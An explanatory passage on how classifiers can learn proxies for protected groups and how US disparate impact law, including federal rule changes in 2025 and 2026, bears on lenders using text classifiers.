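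An employer that deliberately uses a proxy to exclude a group commits disparate treatment. It is less clear what happens when a classifier learns the proxy without anyone intending it. Sharma describes a Federal Reserve definition under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with a group. In Kusner and colleagues' example, a red car is not a proxy for race by that definition, because it predicts accidents through aggressiveness. Yet an insurer that uses car color without using race still overcharges one group. "Netball captain" might also not count as a proxy if it indicates leadership.

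Sharma quotes earlier research in which people in the industry complained that regulators had given them no concrete guidance or metrics for proxies. Lenders often remove a feature they suspect is a proxy, which makes their predictions less accurate. Sharma suggests adjusting the feature instead. For example, the length of someone's credit history reveals age, but a lender could cap it so that it no longer identifies older people but still distinguishes new borrowers from established ones.

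Disparate impact has been the main way to challenge unintended proxies, because it doesn't require proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognised it for employment in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. An employer whose rule disadvantages a group must show that the rule is job-related and necessary for the business.

The federal government has largely stopped supporting such claims. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program notes that the order also told the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to find and stop cases that relied on disparate impact. Several rule changes followed:

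- In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for federally funded programmes, as described in Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*.
- In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it from the main rules on equal access to credit. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives the effective date as 21 July 2026.
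- On 24 July 2026 the health department made a change like the Justice Department's, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

The Justice Department has also issued an opinion that the commission's disparate impact guidelines for employers are unconstitutional. According to HR Dive, the department argues that the threat of liability may push employers into making decisions based on race. Lipton and colleagues' analysis lends this some support, since an employer that wants equal results has to take account of group membership somewhere. But an employer can also respond by dropping an irrelevant test, which requires no decision based on anyone's race. Critics told HR Dive that the president's order violated federal law.

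An agency can't repeal a statute, so job applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that the consumer bureau acknowledged the Supreme Court's decisions allowing such claims in employment and housing. Mortgage lenders therefore still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the new credit rule will matter most for credit cards, personal loans and some car and business loans.

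Wang, Phan and colleagues see a general shift in US law towards ignoring group differences, and cite the Supreme Court's decision against race-conscious university admissions. They add that this doesn't necessarily prohibit algorithms that take account of such differences.

The federal changes make the narrow form of unawareness more attractive to a lender that uses a text classifier on personal loan applications. If the lender leaves out race and doesn't intend to use a proxy, it now has less reason under federal law to check what the remaining words reveal, though state law may still give it a reason to do so. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* points out that many states recognise disparate impact and that New Jersey recently adopted its own rules on it.
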